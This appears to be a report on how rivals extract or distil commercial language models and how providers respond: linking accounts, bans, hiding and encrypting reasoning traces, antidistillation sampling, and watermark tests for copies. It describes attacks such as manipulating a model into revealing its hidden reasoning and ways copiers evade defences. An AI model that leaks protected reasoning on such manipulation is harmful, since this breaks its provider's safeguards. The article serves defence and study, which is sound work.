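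| Usage is very high for the subscription | A team or a reseller shares the account | One programmer runs agents all day |
| Prompts are repetitive and narrow | Somebody is building a training set | An app puts each customer's text into the same template |

A combination of signals is more convincing than any one of them. If 300 new accounts share five payment cards, start work in the same minute and send variations of one prompt, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. The people running the accounts can make such links harder to find. Anthropic says Moonshot did this by using several types of account and several routes to Claude.

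Providers can also use links between accounts to pool their prompts. At the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, each user sent an average of only four prompts over two days, too few for any sensible limit on individual accounts to catch. It would take 375 such users to fill one of Liu, Guo and Dong's windows, so the provider would first have to group the accounts by payment card, device or network address and then test their prompts together. After the campaign, according to Johnson, OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

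Academic researchers cannot study most of this because they have no payment records, devices or network addresses. They have public collections of conversations and extraction queries that they generated themselves, so unlike providers, they know which queries are extraction. A provider can count the extractors it catches but not the ones it misses, so neither it nor outsiders can calculate a detection rate for its real traffic.

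### Why an accurate detector accuses mostly honest people

Extractors are rare among a large provider's customers, and this makes even a good detector unreliable as grounds for a ban. As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to extractors. A detector catches 99% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It flags 99 extractors and 9,999 honest accounts, so the chance that a flagged account belongs to an extractor is

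$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 1\%.$$

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would flag about ten honest accounts for every extractor. Adding a second test with the same accuracy as the original would help more. If the two tests made independent mistakes, both would flag about 98 extractors and 100 honest accounts. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, a start-up that launches an app may trigger both tests by using its full allowance on the first day and sending thousands of similar prompts.

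The result depends heavily on how common extractors are. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to extractors, the original detector would flag 9,900 of those and 9,900 honest accounts. A provider can therefore get much better results by testing a suspicious group, such as new accounts from a known proxy network, than by testing everyone.

A 1% chance that a flagged account is engaged in extraction might justify a closer look but hardly a ban. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies must trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

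### Traffic spread across several providers

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one can detect the whole operation. If a campaign divides its queries equally among four companies with similar amounts of honest traffic, each company receives a quarter of them. The MMD score depends on the square of the extractor's share of traffic, so the expected signal at each company is a sixteenth of what one company would have seen if it had received every query.

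Companies can recover some of this by sharing *indicators*, which are details such as network addresses or prompt patterns that they have already linked to an extractor. OpenAI passed information about the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes a partnership between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share information on preventing such attacks. The three US agencies want cloud companies and firms that offer many models through one interface to take part too, and these firms may know about customers whom the model's developer cannot see.

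Providers can use indicators shared by other companies to narrow their search for extractors. Suppose that one in ten accounts matching such an indicator belongs to an extractor. If the earlier detector, with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, flags one of these accounts, there is a 92% chance that it belongs to an extractor, compared with 1% for a flagged account in the general population.

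Indicators go out of date when operators change their addresses and payment cards. If one company wrongly links an honest customer to a campaign and shares that information, other companies may also treat the customer as a suspect, and the customer may never find out why.

### Bans and identity checks

OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November post. The rate rose over the summer. OpenAI often removes a whole network of accounts at once. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, as 许超 (2026) reports for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

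These figures measure the companies' effort but not how much extraction it prevents, because operators replace banned accounts. Anthropic has early evidence that its newer defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Those defences include better protection for reasoning traces, so the reduction can't be attributed to bans alone.

Banning extractors costs a provider money because they are paying customers. 许超 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic and describes the lost revenue as meaningful. Anthropic acknowledges that a company has a financial incentive to do nothing.

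It is harder to find out how many honest users lose their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals. The successful appeals were about 4% of all appeals and equivalent to 0.14% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because many people with a free account will open another one or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. These figures also predate the large campaigns of 2026.

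Users reported a wave of OpenAI bans on 8 November 2026, and 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected their posts. Many of the banned accounts were shared or used to resell access, but some users said that only they had used their accounts, including one who used the free version to read academic papers. OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared, and banned resellers have an incentive to claim innocence. In a clearer mistake described in the article, OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later. During a ban, someone who depends on ChatGPT for work can lose saved prompts, unfinished projects and material for clients.

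Limits and identity checks are less drastic than bans, but they affect more people. According to 机器之心, OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts can use the same device or payment card. This makes it more expensive to run a network of accounts but could also inconvenience a family that shares a computer.

Anthropic has introduced identity checks for some Claude users. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* explains that an honest person can fail because of a blurry photo, an expired document or a technical fault. Users can try again, and those who run out of attempts can contact Anthropic through an online form. Even users who pass must give Anthropic their identity documents, though they may only want help with an email. Anthropic has also tightened verification for the educational, security-research and start-up offers that extractors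 had exploited.

The best argument for identity checks is that an honest customer usually has to pass only once, while the operator of 20,000 accounts needs 20,000 identities, plus new ones to replace any accounts the provider bans. But operators can buy accounts that other people have already verified. Users reported that the accounts banned in November included some with verified student status, so either people had abused that check or OpenAI had banned real students.

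## Hiding or altering what a copy learns from

A provider can ban only the users it catches copying its model. To limit what undetected copiers can learn, it can withhold the most instructive parts of the model's output from all customers, or alter the text so that a copy trained on it performs worse.

### Removing probabilities and hiding reasoning

Hiding token probabilities makes it much harder for an attacker to calculate a model's final layer, as Carlini and colleagues did. The attacker also cannot train a copy on the target's ranking of alternative tokens. Plain imitation still works, because it needs only the text. Hiding the probabilities also takes a useful measurement away from some honest customers. A company that sorts complaints automatically might use them to decide which complaints a person should read. A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model could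 compare the reseller's probabilities with the official ones.

Hiding the reasoning trace takes more away from a copier. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI send customers the full trace in encrypted form, which seems odd because it is the text they most want to protect.

The reason is that these interfaces can work without storing anything between requests. When a customer asks a second question, the customer's program sends the model the whole conversation again. The model also needs its earlier reasoning. Suppose Claude is looking for a bug and rules out four possible causes in 20,000 tokens of reasoning, then asks the customer's program to run a test. If the next request contains the test result but not that reasoning, Claude might investigate the same four causes again, at the customer's expense.

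The encrypted copy solves this, because the provider can decrypt it for the model when the program sends it back. The provider could instead store the reasoning on its own computers, but it would have to do so for every unfinished conversation, and some customers do not allow an AI company to keep their data.

Encryption stops customers from reading the trace directly. But the model has to read the decrypted trace, along with other text that is largely written by the customer, so a customer may be able to manipulate the model into revealing the trace. OpenAI says the operators of the July 2026 campaign did this without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* describes a similar weakness in Claude, which users could exploit by editing the earlier part of a conversation.

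### Tying reasoning to its conversation

In 2026 both companies responded by tying each piece of encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's interface now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages as before. A provider can make such a check with a *message authentication code*, a short code computed with a secret key:

$$c = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{instructions},\ \text{tools},\ \text{messages},\ \text{encrypted reasoning}).$$

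Only the provider has the key $k$. When the reasoning comes back, the provider recomputes the code from the accompanying conversation. If anyone has changed even a comma in an earlier message, the new code will not match $c$.

When the check fails, Anthropic returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning removed. If so, the model answers without that reasoning, and the response lists what Anthropic removed. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's interface removes the reasoning automatically. An error stops a customer's program but shows the developer that something is wrong, while automatic removal keeps the program running without part of the model's earlier reasoning.

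On some models, Anthropic also ties encrypted reasoning to the account that produced it, so only that account or a linked one can use it. This stops extractors from continuing with the same transcripts from a new account after a ban. It also protects honest customers, who may share a transcript without noticing that its encrypted reasoning contains private information. A stranger who gets the transcript can no longer use Claude to read that information.

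Anthropic introduced the checks in stages:

| Claude model | Conversation check for accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Conversation check for older accounts | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. This spared existing customers a sudden change but exempted any older accounts that resellers already held, until Anthropic applied the check to everyone, starting with the 5.2 models.

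The conversation check covers only one route to the reasoning. Anthropic also restricts moving reasoning from an advanced model to a weaker one with fewer safeguards, and it uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts. OpenAI trains its models to resist such attempts and runs classifiers on requests and answers. It also scans the instructions that a model sends to outside tools. The customer's program runs those tools and can read the instructions, including any reasoning the model copied into them.

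### What the providers measured

Anthropic has described the effect of its defences in three ways that are not equivalent. Its October statement gives an early estimate that distillers harvest 90 to 99% less data, while the summary at the top of the page says the rate of distillation fell by more than 90%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A tenfold drop is 90% and a hundredfold drop is 99%, so the percentages probably refer to reasoning tokens. If so, little can be inferred from them about ordinary answers, which copiers also use for training.

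If distillers had been collecting 10 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% cut, the low end of Anthropic's range, would leave them 1 billion, and a 99% cut would leave them 100 million. Even 100 million tokens would be enough for more than 11,000 traces as long as those DeepSeek-R1 wrote for competition problems. Anthropic can also count only the distillers it has identified, so its figure would improve if some of them became better at hiding, even though they were still collecting data.

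OpenAI measured the share of extraction attempts that succeeded in its own tests. For attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation, the share fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. 日本時事新聞 reports that these figures are averages across the tests.

For reasoning that the model produces for the current request, the rate reportedly fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models. These figures come from DoNews's *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施* (2026), a short item that the Chinese news site labels as AI-generated. They need more caution than the first pair, which O’Shei and 日本時事新聞 also report. If the DoNews figures are right, the current request is now the weaker point. Tying reasoning to its conversation would not help much there, because the model is still writing the reasoning and has not yet sent anything back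 to the customer.

A fall in the success rate from 54.0% to 0.2% would force a copier to make far more attempts. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts at the peak of the July campaign. If each success yielded one trace, that many attempts would produce about 8,640 traces at the old rate and 32 at the new one. Collecting 10,000 traces would take about 5 million attempts instead of 18,500, and that much traffic is easier to detect.

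This assumes that every attempt has the same small chance of success. An average of 0.2% could also mean that one type of attack in 500 works every time, and a copier needs only one that works. The tests also cover only the attacks OpenAI included. The July operators found a flaw that OpenAI had missed, and an internal test from the month before might also have looked reassuring.

### What summaries and answers still give away

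A copier can also train a model without the hidden reasoning trace. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that approximate reasoning, reconstructed from the visible summary and the final answer, can be about as useful for training as the original trace. They first tested this with an open model, whose full traces they could use for comparison, and then applied the approach to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The three companies saw the results before publication and agreed to their release.

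The result depends on whether the copier trains the copy further. Most earlier tests of defences measured a copy immediately after it had trained on the target's answers, but a well-funded lab would probably continue with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on reconstructed reasoning had improved about as much as copies trained on full traces.

Reinforcement learning makes up the difference because it works with whatever the copy occasionally gets right. Suppose a copy solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

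$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 5% for one attempt and 92% for 50. Reinforcement learning can find the rare correct answers and make them more likely, but it has nothing to reward if the copy never solves the problem. In the experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, training on a target's reasoning increased the number of problems a copy could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the correct solutions more frequent. The two together beat either one alone.

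Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone in these experiments, but DeepSeek found the reverse when it distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model. The target models may explain the difference, since R1 was one of the strongest models of its time and Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-parameter target.

OpenAI's experiment gave more support for hiding traces, since the student trained on summaries stayed well behind. But OpenAI used long cybersecurity tasks, and that student apparently trained on the summaries themselves, not on traces reconstructed from them. Javaheri and colleagues used mathematics, where a program can easily check each answer, and the copies they trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters. Hiding traces probably remains more useful in fields where copiers cannot reliably check answers,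 such as legal advice.

Providers could shorten the summaries or drop them, but the final answer also reveals a lot. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher and someone copying the model both need every step, so leaving steps out harms both.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also keep the full text but choose words that are acceptable to a reader and bad for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) does this at each token. A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and the method favours those predicted to do the most damage to a copy.

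The provider does not know what model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It also chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and measures the stand-in's loss $\ell$ on that task. The method then works as follows:

1. The provider calculates $g$, the direction in which a small change to the stand-in's parameters $\phi$ would raise the loss fastest. It does this once, in advance.
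2. It makes a second version of the stand-in by moving the parameters a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. This version is slightly worse at mathematics.
3. Whenever the target model is about to write a token, the provider runs both versions of the stand-in on the text so far and compares the probabilities they give to each candidate token $v$.
4. It raises the target's score for tokens that the worse version likes more than the original does, lowers it for the others, and picks a token at random using the new scores.

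The comparison in the third step gives the estimated harm of each token:

$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log q_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v)-\log q_{\phi}(v)}{\epsilon} \approx g\cdot\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(v).$$

Here $q_\phi(v)$ is the stand-in's probability for token $v$. On the right-hand side, $\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(v)$ is the direction in which training on $v$ moves the stand-in's parameters, making $v$ more likely. The comparison works because multiplying this direction by $g$ shows whether the same movement raises or lowers the loss on mathematics. Two runs of the stand-in give the estimates for all 100,000 candidate tokens at once, whereas calculating each effect separately would take far too long.

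The target then picks each token with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(v)+\lambda\,\Delta(v)\right),$$

where $p(v)$ is the target's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ is the strength of the protection. If $\lambda$ is zero, the target writes as usual.

Suppose the target is choosing between three ways to begin the next step of a solution, at a temperature of 1. The harm estimates are invented:

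| Next word | Estimated harm $\Delta$ | Probability with $\lambda=0$ | With $\lambda=1$ | With $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | −0.5 | 60% | 32% | 4% |
| Then | 0.5 | 30% | 44% | 39% |
| Hence | 1.0 | 10% | 24% | 58% |

All three words are fine for a reader, so this shift doesn't make the answer worse for the customer. At other points in a text, the target gives one token nearly all the probability. After "3 × 4 =", it might give 12 a probability of 99.99% and a wrong number 0.01%. If the estimated harm is 0 for the right number and 1 for the wrong one, the two become equally likely only when $\lambda$ reaches about 9. Low values of $\lambda$ therefore mostly change the wording, and high values also introduce errors.

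Raising the temperature also makes a model's text less useful to a copier, but it makes the model worse too. Savani and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches at settings where the target was equally accurate. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, copies trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than copies trained on ordinary text of the same accuracy. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, one of the method's developers, gave an example in which the target was 80% accurate and the altered traces reduced the copy's accuracy from 62% to about 45%.

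A copy at 45% has still learned something, and the altered text can be noticeable. Kolter described traces that looked mostly reasonable but contained oddities, such as codes from a computer protocol in a problem about schoolchildren's money. He expected that a copier could get around the defence by filtering. Copiers already discard broken replies before training, so this would add little work.

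The harm estimates also depend on the stand-in and the protected task. The damage may be smaller if a copier starts from a model very different from the stand-in, or wants a model for translation when the provider has protected mathematics.

### DOGe and trace rewriting

Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), a 2025 method, builds the defence into the target through training instead of applying it during sampling. It retrains only the target's final layer, which produces the token scores, and rewards the target for correct answers and for text that would mislead models learning from it. After training, the provider does not need to run a stand-in at every token, so each answer takes about as much computation as before. Since only one layer differs, a provider could also keep both versions and use the altered one for selected accounts. Antidistillation sampling is easier to adjust, because a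 provider can change $\lambda$ from one request to the next, whereas changing the strength of DOGe requires more training.

In trace rewriting, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2026, the unmodified target model writes its reasoning and answer normally, and the reasoning is then rewritten so that a copy trained on it learns less. A language model can do the rewriting from written instructions. Rewriting the finished reasoning protects the customer's result better than changing tokens during the reasoning, where one bad token can lead the target to a wrong answer. But it adds delay and cost, because a second model has to process the text.

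These methods are of limited use to a company that already hides its traces, as the large commercial providers do. It would have to alter the summary or the answer instead. Summaries are easy to rewrite, but answers are harder to alter because customers use them and may need every line of a program or proof to be exactly right.

### Altered traces after further training

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether damage from antidistillation sampling survives reinforcement learning. They used a target with 1.5 billion parameters and a copy with 0.5 billion, and altered the target's traces at three strengths:

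| Strength | Relative loss of accuracy in the target | Effect on the copy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost none |
| Mild | 30% | Almost none |
| High | 86% | Still clearly worse |

Before reinforcement learning, the altered traces had made the copies worse, so the defence would have seemed to work if tested only at that point. After reinforcement learning, the copies trained on traces with low and mild alterations performed almost as well as the copy trained on normal traces. They also outperformed a model trained with reinforcement learning but no traces, so even the altered traces had helped the copier.

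The strongest setting worked only because it ruined the target model's accuracy, a relative loss of 86%. A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly would then answer about 11% correctly. No company could sell such a model, and Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

The models in this test were tiny by commercial standards, and a 0.5-billion-parameter copy may recover more easily or less easily than a large one. The test also covers only antidistillation sampling. Still, it gives good reason to distrust any claim about an altered-answer defence, including DOGe or trace rewriting, if the evaluation ended before reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is expensive, and a small company that copies a model for a narrow purpose and does no further training could still be worse off with altered answers.

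### What honest customers pay

The conversation checks affect every customer whose software edits old messages. Long-running agents often do this because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, the customer's program replaces old turns with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Anthropic says compaction is likely the most common reason an integration, the software that connects a product to Anthropic's interface, will need to change. Programs that insert reminders into earlier instructions or change the available tools partway through a conversation may also need to be updated.

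Anthropic replies that it still supports the legitimate uses of these edits in other ways. It offers a compaction feature that keeps the latest turns word for word, and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages. Both are in beta, and customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to check whether they are available there. Customers who use Anthropic's own apps don't need to do anything. Anthropic adds that unchanged conversations are cheaper and faster to process because its computers can reuse more earlier work.

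Developers who aren't ready can have the affected reasoning removed, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. In the bug example, Claude might repeat much of its 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Anthropic recommends the setting only as a temporary measure. A developer who switches to Anthropic's compaction avoids this cost but gives up some control over what the summary keeps.

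**Wrongly blocked requests.** Classifiers meant to detect attempts to extract reasoning can also block honest requests. A teacher who asks for every step of a calculation, or an engineer who asks why an agent deleted a file, may write a prompt that resembles an extractor's. The customer may still have to pay for a blocked request, because the model has already processed it and may have generated thousands of tokens of reasoning before the filter acted. OpenAI's fall in successful extraction from 54.0% to 0.2% does not show how many honest requests were blocked, since a filter that blocked every request would also reduce successful extraction to zero.

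When a model's reasoning is less visible, people who supervise agents lose some of their ability to see a mistake coming. O'Shei, an engineer who writes about AI on his own website, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He accepts that the reasoning is not always reliable but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old test files, and the agent reasons that a folder of customer records is probably test data. A supervisor who reads this reasoning can stop the agent before it deletes the records, but a summary might show only that the agent has identified the files to delete.

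Providers respond to this by offering a summary of the trace and arguing that hiding the full trace protects against copies without safeguards. For routine supervision, a good summary may even be more practical than the full trace, because nobody can read tens of thousands of tokens for every task. But its usefulness depends on whether the model that writes it keeps the one sentence that matters. The provider can still read the full trace but customers can't, so they have to rely more on the provider to notice dangerous behaviour. Customers can partly compensate by watching the agent's actions and requiring approval before it deletes anything.

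### Altering answers for suspects

A provider that altered everyone's answers would also harm customers who distil its model with permission. It can instead alter answers only for users it suspects of extracting the model. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to do this subtly, so that those users don't notice.

Giving a copier's account slightly worse answers has an advantage for the provider over banning it, because a banned operator knows at once that the provider has found the account and opens another. An operator who doesn't notice the change may keep paying for the answers and train a model on them, and the lab may waste weeks of computing time before anyone finds the problem.

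Extractors are so rare that even an accurate detector may flag mostly honest customers. Those customers would pay full price for answers that the provider had deliberately made worse. A customer who loses an account can appeal, but these customers would not know to appeal unless they noticed the change.

The users most likely to be mistaken for extractors also depend on accurate answers. A hospital that sends thousands of similar requests from a template may be flagged for repetition. A researcher who asks a model a standard set of safety questions may be flagged too, and the published results would then describe an altered version of the model that ordinary customers never use.

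Extractors are more likely than ordinary customers to notice the change, because companies that collect answers in bulk already check them for tampering. A small business that uses the model to draft letters has no such checks. The defence works against careless extractors because they don't notice the change, and honest customers are even less likely to notice it.

Anthropic addressed part of this concern in February 2026, when it said it was developing safeguards that make answers less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Published methods do not yet meet that standard, at least where accuracy matters. With antidistillation sampling, the target model becomes less accurate as protection increases. Legitimate customers whom the provider mistakes for extractors would also still get worse answers.

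A provider could reduce the harm by altering answers only for accounts that show several independent signs of extraction, and by changing only style or explanations while leaving code, numbers and medical facts alone. It could also state in its terms that it may alter answers, without saying when. Honest customers would then know that this could happen, though they could not tell whether it had happened to them.

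## Watermarks and tests that identify a copy, and how they can mislead

A provider that hides or alters its model's answers may still be copied, and may then want to prove where a rival's model came from. It can watermark its own model's text in advance, because a copy trained on that text may pick up the watermark. It can also compare the two models' answers for similarities that nobody planted. Both kinds of evidence can lead providers to accuse innocent developers.

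### The green-list watermark

Much later work builds on the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described. It works entirely through the choice of words and adds no hidden characters. For each new token:

1. A program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number. The number looks random, but the same token and key always give the same one.
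2. The number determines how the program splits the vocabulary. A fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens goes on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, and the model then picks a token as usual.

If $\delta$ is 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% probability and only "overcast" is green, the probability of "overcast" rises to 88%. After "Barack", the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.99%, and boosting the green tokens hardly changes that even if "Obama" is red. The watermark therefore appears mostly where more than one token is likely.

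The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position again and counts the green tokens. If $T$ is the number of tokens and $G$ the number of green ones, the score is

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance variation. In a text of 200 tokens with $\gamma = 0.25$, chance alone would make about 50 tokens green, give or take 6.1. If the detector finds 80, then $z = 30/6.1 \approx 4.9$. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed.

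In tests on 200-token texts, with half the vocabulary green and $\delta = 2$, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts. Most of those it missed were passages the model had memorised from human writing, where it had little choice of words. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name 30 times will look watermarked, so the detector should count each repeated sequence only once.

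### The watermark in Claude's text

Google's Gemini chatbots use a watermark called SynthID-Text, and Claude models released since 2 August 2026 carry a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company adopted it to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and does not mention catching copies. Anthropic has since added the watermark to many older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

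SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*). The model draws many candidates from its ordinary probabilities. In each round, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. The detector checks whether a text contains more tokens that score 1 than chance would produce. Which tokens score 1 depends on the preceding words, so the watermark does not make any particular word, such as "overcast", more common overall.

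Anthropic has seen no effect on the quality of Claude's text, and the watermark adds no billed tokens. It therefore burdens honest customers much less than conversation checks or altered answers do. The main risk to them is that someone misreads a detection result. If a woman writes a report in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the watermark covers the whole translation because Claude chose every English word. Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and shows only that Claude may have processed the text.

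### How a copy inherits the watermark

Imitation training makes a copy more likely to produce the tokens its target produces. After any given token, a marked target picks green tokens more often than chance, so the copy learns a slight preference for them without having the key. Researchers working with marked images called a similar effect *radioactivity* in 2020, and *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) adopted the term for language models.

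Researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% watermarked text. The watermark had little effect on the copies' scores on standard tests.

The inherited preference is usually too weak to detect in one answer. Suppose a copy picks green tokens 26% of the time instead of the expected 25%. Over 200 tokens, $z$ would be about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. It would reach 4 at 30,000 tokens and about 11 at 225,000. Sander and colleagues therefore scored hundreds of thousands of tokens from each copy.

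The strength of their evidence depended on what the provider had. A provider with the copy's weights can run marked text through the copy and record which token it would predict at each point, while a provider with only API access has to ask questions and score the answers. The evidence is also stronger if the provider has kept the answers that the copier collected. The table gives results as *p-values*, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the suspect had not trained on marked text.

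| Access to the copy | Has the provider kept the copier's answers? | Marked share of the fine-tuning text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-30}$ |
| API only | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-10}$ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below $10^{-5}$ |
| API only | No | 10% | Below $10^{-5}$ |

The last row applies to a dispute with a rival that keeps its weights private and hid its requests among those of other customers.

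The test can falsely identify a model as a copy if the provider takes its questions from watermarked text. The suspect model may repeat phrases from the question, and the detector then counts the watermark in those phrases. Sander and colleagues tried this on a model that had never been trained on watermarked text. The average p-value was below $10^{-30}$, which would normally be overwhelming evidence that it had been. After they excluded repeated sequences and anything that also appeared in the question, the average was 0.42, as expected for a model with no such training.

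Whether a copy inherits the watermark also depends on the watermark's *window*, the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a one-token window gives 32,000 possible lists, and the training text contains many examples of the common ones. A two-token window gives about a billion, and 14 million tokens of training text can cover at most 1.4% of them. In a test on 30,000 tokens from copies trained only on marked text, the average p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with a one-token window, $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four. The watermark in the training text was about equally easy to detect in all three cases.

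A provider can also miss a copy by testing it on the wrong material. One copy had trained on watermarked English text. The evidence of this was overwhelming when the copy was tested in English, but weakened to a p-value of about 0.008 in the weakest of the other languages tested.

Watermark tests cannot settle the accusations about Claude from the first seven months of 2026. Claude's text carried no watermark until August, so a model trained on its earlier answers could not have acquired one from them.

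### Newer tests for copies

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found a way to detect weaker traces through an API. The provider takes a small, clean model and calculates the direction in which training on the suspect's answers would move its parameters. The provider does the same with answers that the target wrote under its real key, and with answers written under hundreds of *decoy* keys that were never used for customers. It then removes the directions that ordinary models working on the same task have in common, and checks which key's direction is closest to the suspect's.

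If the suspect never learned from text marked with the real key, that key has no reason to rank above the decoys. With $M$ decoys, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key}}{M+1}.$$

With 999 decoys, the real key coming first gives a p-value of 0.001. If four decoys match or beat it, the p-value is 0.005.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 copies trained on the mathematical reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model, with the false-positive rate set at one in a thousand. With the shortest window, their test detected 79% of the copies, compared with 29% for the method of Sander and colleagues. With the longest window tested, it detected 45%, compared with 1.3%. Compressing the copy or training it further with reinforcement learning did not remove the signal, although further training on unmarked text could weaken it. The largest copies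 had 8.2 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a commercial rival hundreds of times that size.

Watermarks are much easier to detect in a copy when the tester has access to its weights. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, passed reliably into copies trained on reasoning traces, but its test needs a model with open weights. Pan and colleagues, who had only a copy's text, found no trace of SynthID-Text in a million tokens when the watermark depended on two preceding tokens. Anthropic says only that Claude's version uses "a few words", so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could detect a copy of Claude through the copy's API.

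Some watermarks transfer to copies much more strongly. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests one designed for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. After the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary Llama model on 40,000 marked texts, the detector flagged 79% to 81% of the copy's individual texts, compared with about 1.4% for a copy trained on unmarked text.

A provider can also watermark something other than token choices. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which introduced trace rewriting, puts the watermark in the rewritten reasoning. It reports that any change drastic enough to hide the watermark also ruined the reasoning as training material. *Asking Back* (2026) puts a marker in how the model interacts with users, for providers that cannot change how their model picks tokens. It acknowledges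 that an attacker who knows the marker can filter it out.

Scores can carry a watermark even when a copier uses the target only to grade answers and collects none of its text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), copies trained on a watermarked grader's scores picked up a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem.

### Copies that lose the watermark

Pan and colleagues tested whether a copier could keep the target's abilities without its watermark. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 questions and answers from a larger model, then compared three countermeasures to the watermark. The table shows their results for a green-list watermark with a one-token window. The last column gives the copy's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning. The Llama model scored 2.64 before this training.

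| Treatment | p-value from 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8\times10^{-79}$ | 3.99 |
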